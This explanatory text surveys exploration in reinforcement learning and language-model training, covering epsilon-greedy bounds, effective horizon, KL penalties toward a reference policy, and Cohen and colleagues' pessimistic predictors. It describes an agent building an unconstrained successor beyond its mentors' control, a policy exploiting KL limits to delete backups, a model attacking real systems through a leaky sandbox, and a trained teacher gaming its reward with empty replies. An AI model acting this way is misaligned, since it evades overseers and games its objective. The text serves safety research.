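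No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. They also note that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may avoid a harmless result that its mentors were never skilled enough to achieve. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop by taking control of the original agent.

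## When noise alone is enough to learn

The choice between noise and deep exploration matters for safety only if the agent has to go far from its current policy to learn something useful. If a series of small policy changes each earns slightly more reward, the agent can learn without straying far from its current policy at any step. Many tasks seem to be like this, including some outside games. Dabney and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a system for cooling data centres had relied heavily on simple random exploration. Researchers have since worked out more precisely which tasks allow this.

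### The myopic exploration gap

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, measure how easily a noisy agent can discover that its policy isn't the best. Suppose the agent follows policy π with epsilon-greedy noise, and another policy π′ would earn more. How soon the agent notices depends on how much more π′ earns and on how often the noise happens to take the agent where π′ would go. The *myopic exploration gap* combines the two:

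$$\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c(\pi')}}$$

In an environment small enough to list in a table, c(π′) is the smallest number c ≥ 1 for which neither π′ nor π is more than c times as likely as the noisy agent to reach any state and take any action there at any step. The better policy π′ need not be the best one, and a small improvement from a nearby policy can give a larger gap than a big improvement from a distant one.

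The number of episodes before the agent abandons a bad policy grows as 1/α², so halving the gap α quadruples that number. Roughly one episode in c is informative, and detecting a difference of Δ in average reward takes about 1/Δ² informative episodes. The agent therefore needs about c/Δ² episodes in total, which equals 1/α². Dann and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form, with extra factors for the horizon and the complexity of the world. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for epsilon-greedy exploration.

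With A actions and H steps, c can be as large as (A/ε)^H, which grows exponentially with H, as in the diver example. But if actions don't affect what happens next, as when a website chooses an advert for each visitor, c is only A/ε. With four actions and ε = 0.1, c is then 40 regardless of the episode's length.

The number c also limits harm, much as the largest probability ratio does. If every possible harm comes from taking a particular action in a particular state, π′ does at most c times as much harm, on average, as the noisy agent does. So an improvement that noise finds quickly can't be vastly more harmful than the noise was, though the policy can still drift far from the baseline over many improvements.

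### Breadcrumbs

Dann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grid on which the agent has 13 steps to reach a goal, just enough if it makes no detour. In the first version, only the goal gives a reward. An agent whose policy goes the wrong way would have to change every action at once, and for many such policies the gap is

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}$$

With four actions and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is about 2.7 × 10²¹. Noise alone has no realistic chance.

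In the second version, someone has left breadcrumbs every B steps along the shortest route, each worth a small reward of 1/(2H). Any policy that falls short could reach one more breadcrumb, or the goal, by changing at most B actions. The gap is then at least

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{2H}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{B/2}$$

For B = 2, 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million, more than two quadrillion times smaller than before. The breadcrumbs divide one search for 13 correct actions into about seven searches for two actions each. This helps because the exploration needed adds up across separate searches but multiplies with every step within a single search.

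In the third version, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. The agent follows them just as easily, but once it has collected them all, it is back to a gap as small as in the first version. Frequent rewards therefore help only if they lead towards a good policy, as they do in many Atari games. Osband and colleagues noted in 2016 that dithering would be hopeless if a game instead gave a small immediate reward for dying.

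Easier tasks can lead an agent toward a harder one. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) describes a long hallway with a separate task for each distance, so the goal of task 20 is twenty steps away. An agent that has solved task 19 can use that policy, plus noise, on task 20. It then has to take 19 steps without a random action, followed by one lucky step. With ε = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a chance of 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or about once in 74 episodes. Solving all twenty tasks in order would take about 650 episodes on average. If an agent attempted only the last task, the expected number of episodes would grow exponentially with the distance to the goal.

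### The effective horizon

The myopic exploration gap is hard to calculate for a real game. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure they could check against the performance of real learning algorithms. They recorded every state, action and reward in 155 environments from three standard collections: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of the Procgen video games and 33 from MiniGrid mazes.

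"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" found that an agent can often learn to act well by watching what happens when it acts at random. In 104 of the 155 environments it studied, the best action in every state is also the one that leads to the highest average reward if all later actions are random. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that explores by drawing actions at random from its own policy, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

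The diver example shows why. Suppose the grid has 20 rows, the chest always holds treasure worth 1, and moving is free. If she goes right on the first square and then acts at random, her chance of reaching the treasure is one in 524,288, compared with zero if she goes left. Going right is better on average, but she would need hundreds of thousands of dives to notice. If there is also a coin worth 1 on each square of the diagonal below the first, going right and then acting at random yields almost two coins on average, while going left yields none, so a few dives are enough. The coins would help just as much if she received them only at the end of the dive, because a partly correct dive would still earn more than a completely wrong one.

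On the original grid, each step to the right reduces the reward by 0.0005. This penalty outweighs a one in 524,288 chance of treasure, so going left looks better under random play no matter how much data she collects. She would have to plan many steps ahead before assuming random moves for the rest to see the advantage of going right.

The *effective horizon* measures how far ahead an agent has to plan in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy":

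1. From the start, the agent tries every possible sequence of k actions. It tries each one m times and finishes every episode with random actions.
2. It averages the total reward for each sequence and keeps the first action of the best one.
3. It repeats this from the next step, always beginning with the actions it has kept, until it has a plan for the whole episode.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes

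$$T^2A^k m=T^2A^{H},\qquad H=k+\log_A m$$

steps in total. The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, it is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, while the worst case for 50 steps is about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

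Across the environments that PPO solved, the effective horizon ranked difficulty with a correlation of 0.81, and the correlation for DQN was 0.74. By comparison, the learning times of PPO and DQN had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed at all. That accuracy is impressive for PPO, where always guessing "success" would be right 61% of the time, but less so for DQN, where the same guess would be right 75% of the time and an older measure reached 85%.

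These results don't require perfectly predictable environments. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the environments repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of them, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible reward by choosing whatever worked best under random play. A version of GORP with neural networks solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and it solved none that both DQN and PPO failed to solve.

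All of these algorithms explore through noise, so the experiments show where noise is enough but not what deep exploration would have added. In 36 of the 155 predictable environments, neither PPO nor DQN found the best policy. The environments were also short, at most 200 steps, and most of the Atari ones allowed only two actions per second.

The effective horizon normally assumes that the agent starts by acting completely at random, which near a cliff or on a road would be far more dangerous than following a baseline policy with ε = 0.1. So a short effective horizon doesn't mean an agent can learn while staying close to its baseline.

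Laidlaw and colleagues criticise the myopic exploration gap because it depends on the agent's current policy. They describe a world with two routes, one slightly better than the other. Random play quickly reveals the better route, but an agent that has settled on the worse one would have to change every action at once to switch. The gap is therefore tiny, even if the agent would never have settled there. The criticism is fair for an agent that starts from nothing, but an agent with a trusted baseline has already settled on a route, so the gap is the more relevant warning for it.

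### Repeating an action

Between ordinary noise and deep exploration lies the method that Dabney and colleagues call εz-greedy. At each step, the agent follows its policy with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it draws a random action and a random duration n, and repeats the action for n steps before it chooses again. The probability of each duration falls with its square:

$$z(n)\propto\frac{1}{n^{2}}$$

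About 61% of repetitions last one step, 6% last at least ten and 0.6% last at least a hundred. Biologists have observed a similar pattern in foraging animals, which mix many short movements with a few very long ones. Dabney and colleagues chose this distribution because, on a test chain with rewards at increasing distances, agents using distributions without such a long tail either switched actions too soon or hardly ever stopped exploring.

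Repetition removes much of the protection that noise otherwise gives against distant hazards. Take an agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 that is free to choose its next action. The chance that it now takes the wrong action at least k times in a row is:

| Wrong steps in a row | Ordinary epsilon-greedy | With random repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 150 |
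| 10 | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 310 |
| 50 | 1 in 10⁶⁵ | 1 in 1,600 |

The agent also spends more time away from its policy. Dabney and colleagues usually capped durations at 10,000 steps, which makes the average duration about six steps. With ε = 0.1, random actions take up about 40% of a long run instead of 10%.

These excursions don't rely on a hypothesis or an estimate of uncertainty. Dabney and colleagues count this as an advantage, because bad value estimates can't distort the exploration. But it also means that nothing the agent learns makes it stop sooner, so it keeps making long excursions as long as ε stays above zero, even into places it already knows to be bad.

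Repetition worked surprisingly well for learning. It beat ordinary epsilon-greedy on four small tasks with rare rewards, including a version of the diver's grid in which each button always has the same effect. When the effect varied from square to square, the advantage disappeared. Dabney and colleagues also added repetition to R2D2, a successor to DQN that has a memory, and measured its average shortfall from human scores on 57 Atari games. The shortfall was 0.102 with the original agent, 0.096 with a bootstrapped ensemble and 0.077 with repetition. A curiosity method did better on some of the hardest games but worse overall, at 0.151. The figures come from three runs, so the difference between 0.096 and 0.077 may not mean much, but on these games, sticking to one hypothesis evidently offered the agent little that repeating an action couldn't.

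Dabney and colleagues expect the method to fail in a grid full of mines that end the episode, or in an environment where the agent can spend thousands of steps walking into a wall. They suggest having the agent stop repeating an action early when the value estimates change.

Hu, Weng and Ban (2024), in *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the length of repetitions depend on how familiar the surroundings are. If the agent's training data contain a state s about N(s) times, it repeats its previous action there with probability

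$$\frac{\alpha}{\max\left(1,\sqrt{N(s)}\right)}$$

where α is now a setting that the designer chooses. With α = 1, the value they used, the agent always repeats its action in a new state, half the time after four visits and a tenth of the time after a hundred. On simulated robots, this learned faster than durations drawn from a fixed distribution, especially in walking tasks, which need frequent small corrections. Repetition now fades with experience, as the excursions of posterior sampling do. But the agent is least able to change course where it knows least. A cautious designer would want the opposite, at the price of seeing fewer new places. The coloured noise that López and Cruz tested in 2026 keeps its schedule regardless of where the robot is.

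### A test before choosing a method

The effective horizon suggests a test that a designer could run in a simulator. GORP can finish its episodes with a policy trained beforehand instead of random play. Laidlaw and colleagues also did this in 82 of their environments, and a designer can do the same with a baseline policy plus a little noise.

1. Choose some typical situations along the baseline's path. In each, try every action once, let the noisy baseline finish the episode, and repeat until the averages settle. If episode rewards vary with a standard deviation of 10, then 400 episodes per action are enough to make a difference of 2 stand out.
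2. If some action clearly beats the baseline's choice, noise will probably find it. The remaining safety question is whether there are hazards one or two steps from the path.
3. If no action stands out, try sequences of two or three. With four actions and ε = 0.1, noise produces a particular sequence of unusual actions about once in 1,600 attempts for two steps and once in 64,000 for three. Compare these numbers with the episodes available on the real system.
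4. If that is too many, check whether holding one action for a while leads anywhere better. This is worth trying only if the action has much the same effect everywhere and no hazard lies in its direction.
5. If none of this helps, only deep exploration is likely to find an improvement, and the designer has to decide whether the possible gain justifies the risk.

The test can mislead in two ways. First, small rewards that lead toward a suboptimal policy would pass it easily, and the agent would learn quickly and then get stuck. Second, if nothing beats the baseline, the baseline may already be the best policy, or a much better one may be out of reach. The results look the same under these two possibilities, so a designer needs some other reason to believe a better policy exists, such as a competitor's robot that does the same job in half the time.

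## Exploration around a reference policy in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. It is therefore a policy whose actions are tokens and whose state is the text. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model gets no feedback on answers it never writes, so it has to explore too.

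### Tokens, plans and prompts

The simplest way to get varied answers is to sample tokens at a chosen temperature, using the Boltzmann rule. This resembles dithering because each token is a fresh random draw. A higher temperature makes unusual tokens more likely everywhere, including where they ruin the answer. Suppose that at each of 100 points in a proof, one token is right with a probability of 99% and another is wrong with a probability of 1%. At temperature 1, the model completes the proof without an error 37% of the time. At temperature 1.5, the wrong token's probability rises to about 4.5%, and only 1% of proofs are free of errors.

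Token sampling only partly resembles dithering. An agent that takes a random step on the seven squares usually turns back at the next step, but a language model continues from whatever it has written. If it happens to draw "by induction" at the start of a proof, the following tokens will probably carry out an induction. A single random token can thus commit the model to a plan, provided the model can already start and continue it.

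The counterpart of deep exploration is to commit at the start to a plan, a hypothesis about the task, or a particular wording of the prompt, which changes the probabilities of all later tokens. These methods can take a model further from its usual behaviour than temperature does, so it matters how strongly training pulls the model back towards it.

### The pull towards the reference

Designers can keep the new policy close to the reference policy, π_ref, by subtracting a penalty for the KL divergence between the two. For a prompt x and a complete response y with reward R(x, y), the objective is

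$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A small η gives a strong pull towards the reference, and a large η a weak one. Exactly one policy maximises this objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\eta R(x,y)\right)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\left(\eta R(x,y')\right)$$

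It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(ηR) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reference made all responses equally likely, this would be the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1/η. To see why no other policy does better, one can use the formula for π* to rewrite the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z(x)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

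The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(ηR) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does its average, Z. A response can therefore become at most e^η times more or less likely than under the reference. This limit is about 2.7 for η = 1 and 148 for η = 5.

Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer worth 0.5 in 99% of cases and an excellent one worth 1 in the other 1%. The best policy under the objective then depends heavily on η:

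| η | Limit on the rise in probability | Chance of the excellent answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 148 times | 11% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 485 million times | 99.6% | 0.998 |

The limit also applies to harm. The result that Carey sets out for the largest probability ratio implies that a policy with η = 1 does at most 2.7 times as much unforeseen damage on average as the reference, as long as unforeseen benefits don't hide damage in the reference's average. With η = 20, the limit is too high to be useful.

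The limit depends on what the designer scores. If each of ten turns in a conversation earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the agent maximises the total, a conversation can become almost e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than under the reference policy at η = 1. The limit applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, wrote that all leading language models of the time were trained with this kind of pull toward a reference policy. In the newer *Prompt Driven Exploration*, the training loss for robots that follow written instructions limits how far an update moves the policy from the one that collected the latest data. It has no term for the distance from the original policy, so the e^η limit doesn't apply.

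### Why noise can be enough near the reference

Staying close to the reference also makes exploration easier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied training on human preferences, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference.
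2. It records which answer the person prefers.
3. It finds the reward function that best explains all the preferences so far.
4. It puts these estimated rewards into the formula for π* and uses the result as its next policy.

This is called greedy sampling because the algorithm adds no bonus for uncertainty to its estimates. In an ordinary bandit problem, this would often fail, because a greedy agent can settle on one action and never test the others. Here the policy remains random, and every answer keeps at least 1/e^η of its reference probability, so the agent keeps trying all of them.

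Wu and colleagues proved that the regret of this method grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, for a fixed class of reward functions with bounded complexity. The rewritten objective helps explain why, because it shows that the regret in a round is the KL divergence from π*, divided by η. If the reward estimates are off by a small amount e, this divergence is of order (ηe)², so the regret is of order ηe². Errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, so their squares shrink like 1/t, and over a million rounds the values of 1/t add up to about 14. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret is often proportional to the error itself, and the values of 1/√t add up to about 2,000 over the same number of rounds.

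The estimates also have to be accurate for the answers that the *current* policy is likely to give, even though the data came from earlier policies. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows how the pull towards the reference ensures this. Any two policies of the form of π* differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in the probability of any answer, so earlier policies must have given the current policy's common answers fairly often too. This factor has much the same role as the number c in the myopic exploration gap, which measures how rarely noise reaches what a better policy would do.

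For an agent that observes rewards directly, their bound on the regret of greedy sampling is

$$O\left(\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right)$$

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. The corresponding bound for an optimistic algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertain answers, is

$$O\left(\eta\, d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right)$$

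Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how long an agent can keep meeting cases for which its earlier data give little guidance. Greedy sampling has the better bound when d is greater than e^(2η) log T. Ignoring constants, for a million rounds this means a d above about 100 when η = 1 and above about 300,000 when η = 5. Directed exploration therefore gains the advantage as η increases and the pull toward the reference policy weakens. For very large η, the optimistic algorithm has another bound that grows with √(dT) and does not depend on η.

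Wang and colleagues tested this on a tiny problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of η, and the optimistic algorithm eventually overtook it. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, which used six actions and η = 1, the two approaches performed about equally, with optimism slightly ahead. Neither paper tested a language model.

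These theorems measure regret against π*, the best policy near the reference, not the best policy overall. In the example with the excellent answer, an agent at η = 1 has zero regret when it gives that answer 1.6% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.51. A policy that always gave it would earn 1. Greedy sampling is therefore enough to learn the best small adjustment to the reference, but it may be far from enough to find an answer that the reference almost never gives and learn to give it reliably.

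An algorithm can use optimism to direct its exploration and still limit how far its policy moves from the reference. If it adds its bonus to the estimated reward before applying the formula, and the sum lies between 0 and 2, no answer becomes more than e^(2η) times as likely as under the reference policy. At η = 1, that limit is 7.4, compared with 2.7 without the bonus.

### What the base model rarely writes

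Researchers often want a model to go further, for example to find a proof that it would almost never write by itself. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much this depends on the base model, their term for the model before reinforcement learning. They count two costs separately: how many answers someone has to score, and how many answers the computer has to draw from the model. Their main quantity is the *coverage coefficient*:

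$$C=\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the base model writes the required proof once in ten million attempts and the target policy writes it nearly every time, C is about ten million. With rewards from 0 to 1, C can't exceed e^η.

Online DPO, a common training method, draws its answers from the current policy and has no mechanism for seeking out new ones. In the worst case, the number of scored answers it needs grows in proportion to C. A variant called XPO adds an exploration bonus and needs only about d²/ε² scored answers however large C is, where d is now the number of features that describe an answer and ε is the permitted shortfall. But Foster and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute XPO's updates.

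They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this computation. In their hardest cases, a single hidden answer earns the high reward. An algorithm can either search through all possible settings of the model, which takes time exponential in d, or draw from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes about C attempts. When there are enough features, an algorithm that doesn't score a large share of all possible answers needs at least on the order of C or e^(η/2) draws, whichever is smaller.

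Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs close to what is possible:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model. It asks for scores only when the two answers in a pair differ in a way that the earlier pairs don't cover.
2. It estimates the reward from all the scores so far.
3. It draws further answers from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the estimate is too uncertain, it treats the difference in reward as zero.
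4. It asks for scores for the answers it keeps, and returns to step 2.

The number of draws grows in proportion to C, but the number of scored answers doesn't depend on it. The rule in step 3 also means that the algorithm never favours an answer because of a poorly supported reward estimate, as an optimistic agent would. Foster and colleagues introduced the rule to save computation, but a cautious designer might also want it for this reason.

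An agent can explore even more efficiently by going step by step, if a model can express the best policy token by token. Suppose a proof needs twenty choices, and the best policy makes each of them twice as often as the base model. C is then 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole proof, but 2 at each step. The breadcrumbs in Dann and colleagues' grid helped in the same way.

The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for an answer to the reference's. It also limits unforeseen damage. When C is a million, finding the answer takes about a million draws from the reference, and the bound on damage is a million times the reference's. Better exploration reduces how many answers someone has to score, but it doesn't reduce C.

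### Rewarding answers that differ

Some researchers suspect that current training mainly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. One check is to draw k answers to each question and measure how often at least one is correct. Standard reinforcement learning raises this success rate for small k but can lower it for large k, because the trained model tries fewer different approaches.

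Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, address this by rewarding answers that differ from one another. They take the model's internal activity at each token of an answer, average it over the answer, and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. The novelty of a new answer, given earlier answers h₁, h₂ and so on, is

$$h^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}h$$

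where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Take λ = 1 and lists of length 1. An answer that points in an entirely new direction then scores 1, and one that points the same way as nine earlier answers scores 1/10. Because h comes from the model itself, two proofs that share an idea can count as similar even when their wording differs.

The first experiments involved no training. They drew a large pool of answers from the model, picked the most varied ones, and passed only those to a checker. Compared with picking answers at random, this improved efficiency for a 14-billion-parameter model by more than 50% on three of four tasks in mathematics and puzzles and on one in programming. Efficiency was measured by the number of answers checked before a correct one.

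The gains were largest on the hardest questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their internal activity reflects the differences between answers less well. The method also failed to help when the pool of answers was sampled at high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

Choosing from a pool keeps the agent close to the reference policy. If it picks 64 answers from a pool of 2,048, an answer's chance of filling each of the 64 places is on average at most 32 times what it would be if the model had written 64 answers directly. Nobody runs or follows the discarded answers, which makes the method attractive where testing is expensive. In protein design, it needed an average of 6.7 candidates to find a plausible one, compared with 240 for random picking, though two computer-calculated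 scores replaced laboratory tests.

They then added the novelty score to the reward during training and compared this with GRPO, a common method that draws a group of answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. On a set of competition problems from 2024, their model needed 80 answers per question to match the success rate that GRPO reached with 256. With novelty rewards, training also no longer reduced the success rate below the original model's when many answers were drawn per question.

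The trained model's answers were less likely under the base model than those of a model trained with plain GRPO. The method is meant to do this, but it also moves the policy further towards answers for which the base model is a poor guide. The novelty score compares an answer only with others in the same batch, so the incentive to explore doesn't fade as the agent learns, whereas exploration by posterior sampling does. The tasks were mathematics problems, where a strange answer does no damage, and the experiments didn't measure harm.

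### Committing to a hypothesis or a prompt

Language models can also carry out posterior sampling more directly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides the steps of PSRL among three language models. The first takes a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty and generates one plausible hypothesis about the world. The second acts on that hypothesis for the whole episode. The third updates the summary based on what happened. Their instructions don't mention exploration, which comes entirely from the algorithm.

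In one test, the agent had eight attempts to find a three-digit code with no repeated digits. There are 720 such codes, and after guessing each digit, the agent learned whether it was right, misplaced or absent. In another test, it had six attempts to guess a five-letter word in Wordle. The agent did better in both than three other designs for language agents, including one that writes itself advice after each failure. That advice tended to recommend exploring in general terms, without specifying what to try.

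The agent did less well when the outcomes of its actions were partly random. In a small river world, swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time and leads to a reward of 1, while staying at the start yields 0.005. With GPT-4o, the agent couldn't keep its summary accurate. With o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, it matched the original PSRL on a river with three positions but again had trouble planning on a longer one. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these failures may no longer occur.

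In a bandit problem with five options, the model that draws hypotheses often just favoured the option with the most successes so far, even at temperature 1. Raising its temperature to 1.2 made it explore properly, and over 100 rounds the agent did better than ordinary Thompson sampling. Randomness in the tokens can thus supply the variety that deep exploration needs, if it is applied to the hypothesis rather than to each action.

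The other result comes from a simulated help desk, where the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's problem. Its initial list of possible causes sometimes left out the true one. Posterior sampling cannot add a missing cause, and the agent performed about as well as the other designs. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct, the agent did much better than the others. If the true cause is missing, an agent that keeps to its hypotheses will confidently lead customers through the wrong repairs.

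Robots that follow written instructions can explore by changing the instruction. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, a robot told to "close the microwave" reached for a nearby mug instead, apparently because it had learned a similar task with that mug. Action noise varied how it reached for the mug. A second model watched videos of the failures and suggested "push on the microwave door until it shuts", and the robot then sometimes closed the door, before further training. As the robot gets better at following the original instruction, it practises with that instruction more often.

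On a real robot arm, the average success rate across three tasks was 15% before reinforcement learning (9 of 60 test attempts, 20 per task). After 128 practice attempts per task, it was 20% (12 of 60) with action noise and 45% (27 of 60) with changed instructions. Rewording the instructions at random did less well than rewording them in response to failures. Holding a random change to the network's weights for a whole attempt also did less well in simulation, so keeping one change throughout an attempt doesn't by itself explain the gain.

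The method was less useful for language tasks. In competitive programming, it sped up learning at first, but ordinary training achieved better final results. In competition mathematics, the final results were equal. A model that already writes in many different ways may benefit less from having its task reworded.

Rewording an instruction can move a robot far from its normal behaviour. In simulation, the policy under the trial wordings differed from the policy under the original instruction by about 1.2 nats per action at the start of training, with a wide margin of error, and by about 0.3 nats at the end. At 1.2 nats per action, the difference adds up to 60 nats over 50 actions. But the distance wasn't always dangerous. In one real task, the robot hit an obstacle under the original instruction but avoided it under a new wording that told it to move higher. The paper doesn't report collision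 rates for either method.

An agent that writes code or uses a computer usually practises in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems so that mistakes do no harm. But a misconfiguration can connect the sandbox to the internet. If designers are testing how well a model breaks into computers and have told it that all its targets are simulated, the model may then attack a real company's systems. Such an accident would happen in an evaluation, not during exploration in training, so it wouldn't show which way of exploring is safer. But designers who allow bold exploration because it happens in a sandbox rely on the same kind of separation.

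### When the reference only predicts a trusted policy

Limiting a policy's distance from a reference policy protects people only if the reference is safe. For a language model, the reference is usually a network that predicts what people would write. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to this predictor doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would write.

Suppose a trusted administrator would never delete a company's backups. A predictor trained on the administrator's work doesn't have enough data to rule out deletion in an unfamiliar situation, so it assigns deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always deletes the backups in that situation has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the administrator. A designer who allows up to 10 nats of divergence from the predictor therefore permits the deletion,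 even though the administrator would never do it.

Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Something happens that has never happened before in the agent's history.
2. The predictor has no evidence of what the trusted people would do now. It can't rule out that they would switch to a completely different way of behaving.
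3. It gives more probability to switches that have a short description. "From now on, do whatever earns the most reward" is short.
4. The agent makes that switch and pays for it once in KL divergence. From then on, the predictor treats the new behaviour as the pattern to continue, so keeping it up costs little.

If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor gives it a weight of at least one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The agent's total KL divergence from the predictor is then at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. This limit is the same no matter how safely the people who produced the data behaved. More data helps only because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complicated, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

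Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy as the reference. The agent would shift as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest reward, including ones that the trusted policy never takes. A finite KL divergence at least rules those out.

No computer can run the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The trained model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it. They therefore built a network whose total KL divergence over the conversation could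 not exceed a set limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few empty replies. After those, further empty replies were likely under the original model, so they added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward empty replies, but less successfully. An automatic judge preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

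A policy that diverges from the reference by ten nats can always show a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly stayed silent while a student apologised for bothering them. If so, the trained policy was further from the training data than from the reference, which models that data. They also found that empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same total allowance for divergence was spread over more tokens. A small divergence per token is therefore not reassuring if the total is large.

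The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern with little divergence from the predictor. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is always simple, which the theorem also requires. It involved six usable training runs and one artificial reward, and the only harm was a rude teacher. The e^η limit still holds despite the objection, but in a weaker form: at η = 1, the trained model does a bad thing in response to a prompt at most 2.7 times as often as the predictor would. That is reassuring if the predictor almost never does it, but much less so at η = 10, where the factor is 22,000.

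The objection is most serious for agents that explore deliberately, because a novelty bonus leads them to situations unlike the predictor's data, where the predictor is least certain. An agent that keeps to familiar situations faces unprecedented ones only if they happen to arise.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* predictor. It keeps a set of models that could plausibly describe the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows:

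$$\nu_{\alpha}(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\alpha}}\nu(a)$$

The set 𝓜^α contains the models with enough weight given the data, and a smaller α lets in more of them. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The pessimistic predictor takes the lowest of the three probabilities for each action, which is 0.7 for A and 0 for B, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

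If the true description of the trusted policy is in the set, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within 10 nats of the predictor is then also within 10 nats of the trusted policy, and it can't do anything the trusted policy would never do. A designer can make the true description as likely as desired to stay in the set by choosing a small enough α.

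One drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask, mostly where its models disagree, so it leaves much of its exploration to a person, as Mentee does. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, but it could be high for long periods in a new field. A policy tied to what people might do may also miss the best results that a more capable system could reach.

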